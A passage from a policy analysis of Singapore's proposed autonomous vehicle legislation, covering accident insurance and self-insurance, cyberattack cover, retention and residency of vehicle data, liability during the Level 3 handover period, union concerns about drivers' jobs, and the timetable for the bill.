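MOT is also considering company-wide insurance policies and self-insurance for large companies. A company that insures itself avoids paying for an insurer's costs and profit, and one with thousands of vehicles can predict its yearly claims fairly well. Roundtable participants worried that a parent company abroad might set up a local subsidiary with little money, which could close after a serious crash and leave victims with nobody to claim from. The lawyers wanted adequate cover from an insurer licensed in Singapore before any AV goes on the road. If the government allows self-insurance, it should at least require a large deposit that grows with the fleet. The S$1.5 million minimum in the 2017 Rules could run out after a few catastrophic injuries.

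Cyberattacks are harder to insure against than ordinary crashes because they can affect many vehicles at once. Ordinary crashes are mostly independent, so an insurer covering 50 shuttles will rarely face several serious claims on one day. An attacker who got into the fleet's control system could cause that many crashes within a minute. The lawyers insisted that insurers should not be able to refuse a victim's claim because a hacker caused the crash, and those who specialise in cybersecurity thought cover would be difficult but not impossible to get. A shared fund for such attacks, paid for by the industry, might make it affordable to guarantee that victims are compensated.

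### What data the government wants

The ministry wants fleet operators and developers to provide specified data, which officials would use to check safety and compliance, manage and investigate incidents, and plan transport. The data includes video from on-board cameras and the vehicle's location, and companies would have to keep it for three years.

These uses require data at very different speeds. If a shuttle is blocking a junction, LTA needs its position within seconds. Investigators need the video soon after a crash, before anybody can lose or alter it, while transport planners can wait a month for a summary. Requiring all data to be sent live would be expensive and would give officials continuous video of the streets, so the Act should set a separate deadline for each use.

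The 2017 Rules require companies to keep vehicle data for three years, which is also how long an adult in Singapore generally has to sue over an injury. A cyclist who sues on the last permitted day might therefore find that the company has just deleted the recording. For an injured child, the time limit generally does not start running until adulthood, so the evidence could disappear many years before the claim. The Act could fix this cheaply by requiring companies to keep the data from any injury accident until the claim is over. It should also require them to give the injured person a copy, which might help more than a presumption about defects.

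Another proposal is to protect privacy and national security with "calibrated data residency requirements", or rules about keeping data in Singapore. AVs continuously film people, buildings and roads, and both software suppliers in Punggol are Chinese firms. The lawyers noted that Singapore generally has no such requirements and has promised in trade agreements not to impose them without a legitimate public policy reason. They wanted the ministry to examine the idea further with other agencies.

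The effect of a data storage rule would depend on whether it required companies to keep a copy in Singapore or banned them from sending data abroad. A local copy would give investigators what they need at little cost. An export ban would protect sensitive footage better, but engineers abroad could study a near miss or retrain their software on it only through a system in Singapore. The government could ban the export of footage from sensitive sites and allow the rest once software had blurred faces and number plates.

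### Level 3 cars and the handover period

The main proposals concern Levels 4 and 5, but one chapter of the paper covers Level 3 cars, whose drivers must take over when prompted. MOT asked who should be liable for a crash that happens after the prompt but before the driver takes control.

Hamzah reports that Britain gives the driver a fixed period to take over after a request, probably based on a reasonable human reaction time with a buffer. When the period ends, the law treats the driver as fully aware and in control. If the period were ten seconds, the driver would be responsible for a crash twelve seconds after the request, but would be responsible for a crash after four seconds only if they had already taken over.

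A fixed period is clear and easy to check against a recording, but people vary in how quickly they are ready to drive. Somebody who has been reading may hold the wheel within three seconds and still not understand the traffic around the car. A car on an expressway at 90 km/h covers 250 metres in ten seconds, so the system has to keep driving safely for the whole period. If the human never responds, the system should bring the car to a stop, whatever the law then assumes about who is in control.

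The roundtable's solution for shuttles would not work for a private Level 3 car, which has no fleet operator. The owner's insurer could pay the victim first, then recover the money from the manufacturer if the system failed before the period ended.

### Responses and the timetable

By early December 2026 the ministry did not appear to have published a summary of the responses or announced which options it had chosen. The lawyers' response is the most detailed one made public. Insurers and AV companies had mostly raised their concerns about fault and premiums in the press, some of them well before the consultation.

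The labour movement's public comments have been mainly about jobs. Its members of Parliament supported the bill in the October debate on extending the sandbox, NTUC reports. Yeo Wan Ling quoted a driver who, having heard that nearly 10,000 people had ridden the Punggol shuttles, asked whether that would mean 10,000 fewer jobs. She wanted the government to track drivers' trips, waiting times and earnings before the fleets grow, and to keep consulting the two drivers' associations. Melvin Yong asked how the government would measure whether it was keeping its promise not to introduce AVs faster than it could support the drivers affected. He suggested counting how many workers had retrained and found suitable new jobs. Unions also have an interest in the liability rules, since many of the new jobs are for safety operators, who could face prosecution during testing.

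The government aims to introduce the bill in 2027. Berita Harian's *Kenderaan Berautonomi* (2026) reports that the Act is meant to support a gradual rollout that gives people more travel choices and complements public transport. In July Sun said the Act and a cybersecurity framework would cover an AV's whole life, from technical approval to incident management, and the government would phase them in as the industry matures.

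The first phase of the new rules should cover compensation. The Ministry of Transport extended the sandbox to keep existing services running, and its factsheet on the extension bill lists no change to how victims of AV accidents are compensated. Waymo plans to start carrying passengers in driverless cars in 2028. If the new rules are not in force by then, a cyclist hit by a driverless taxi will still have to prove that somebody was careless to be compensated.
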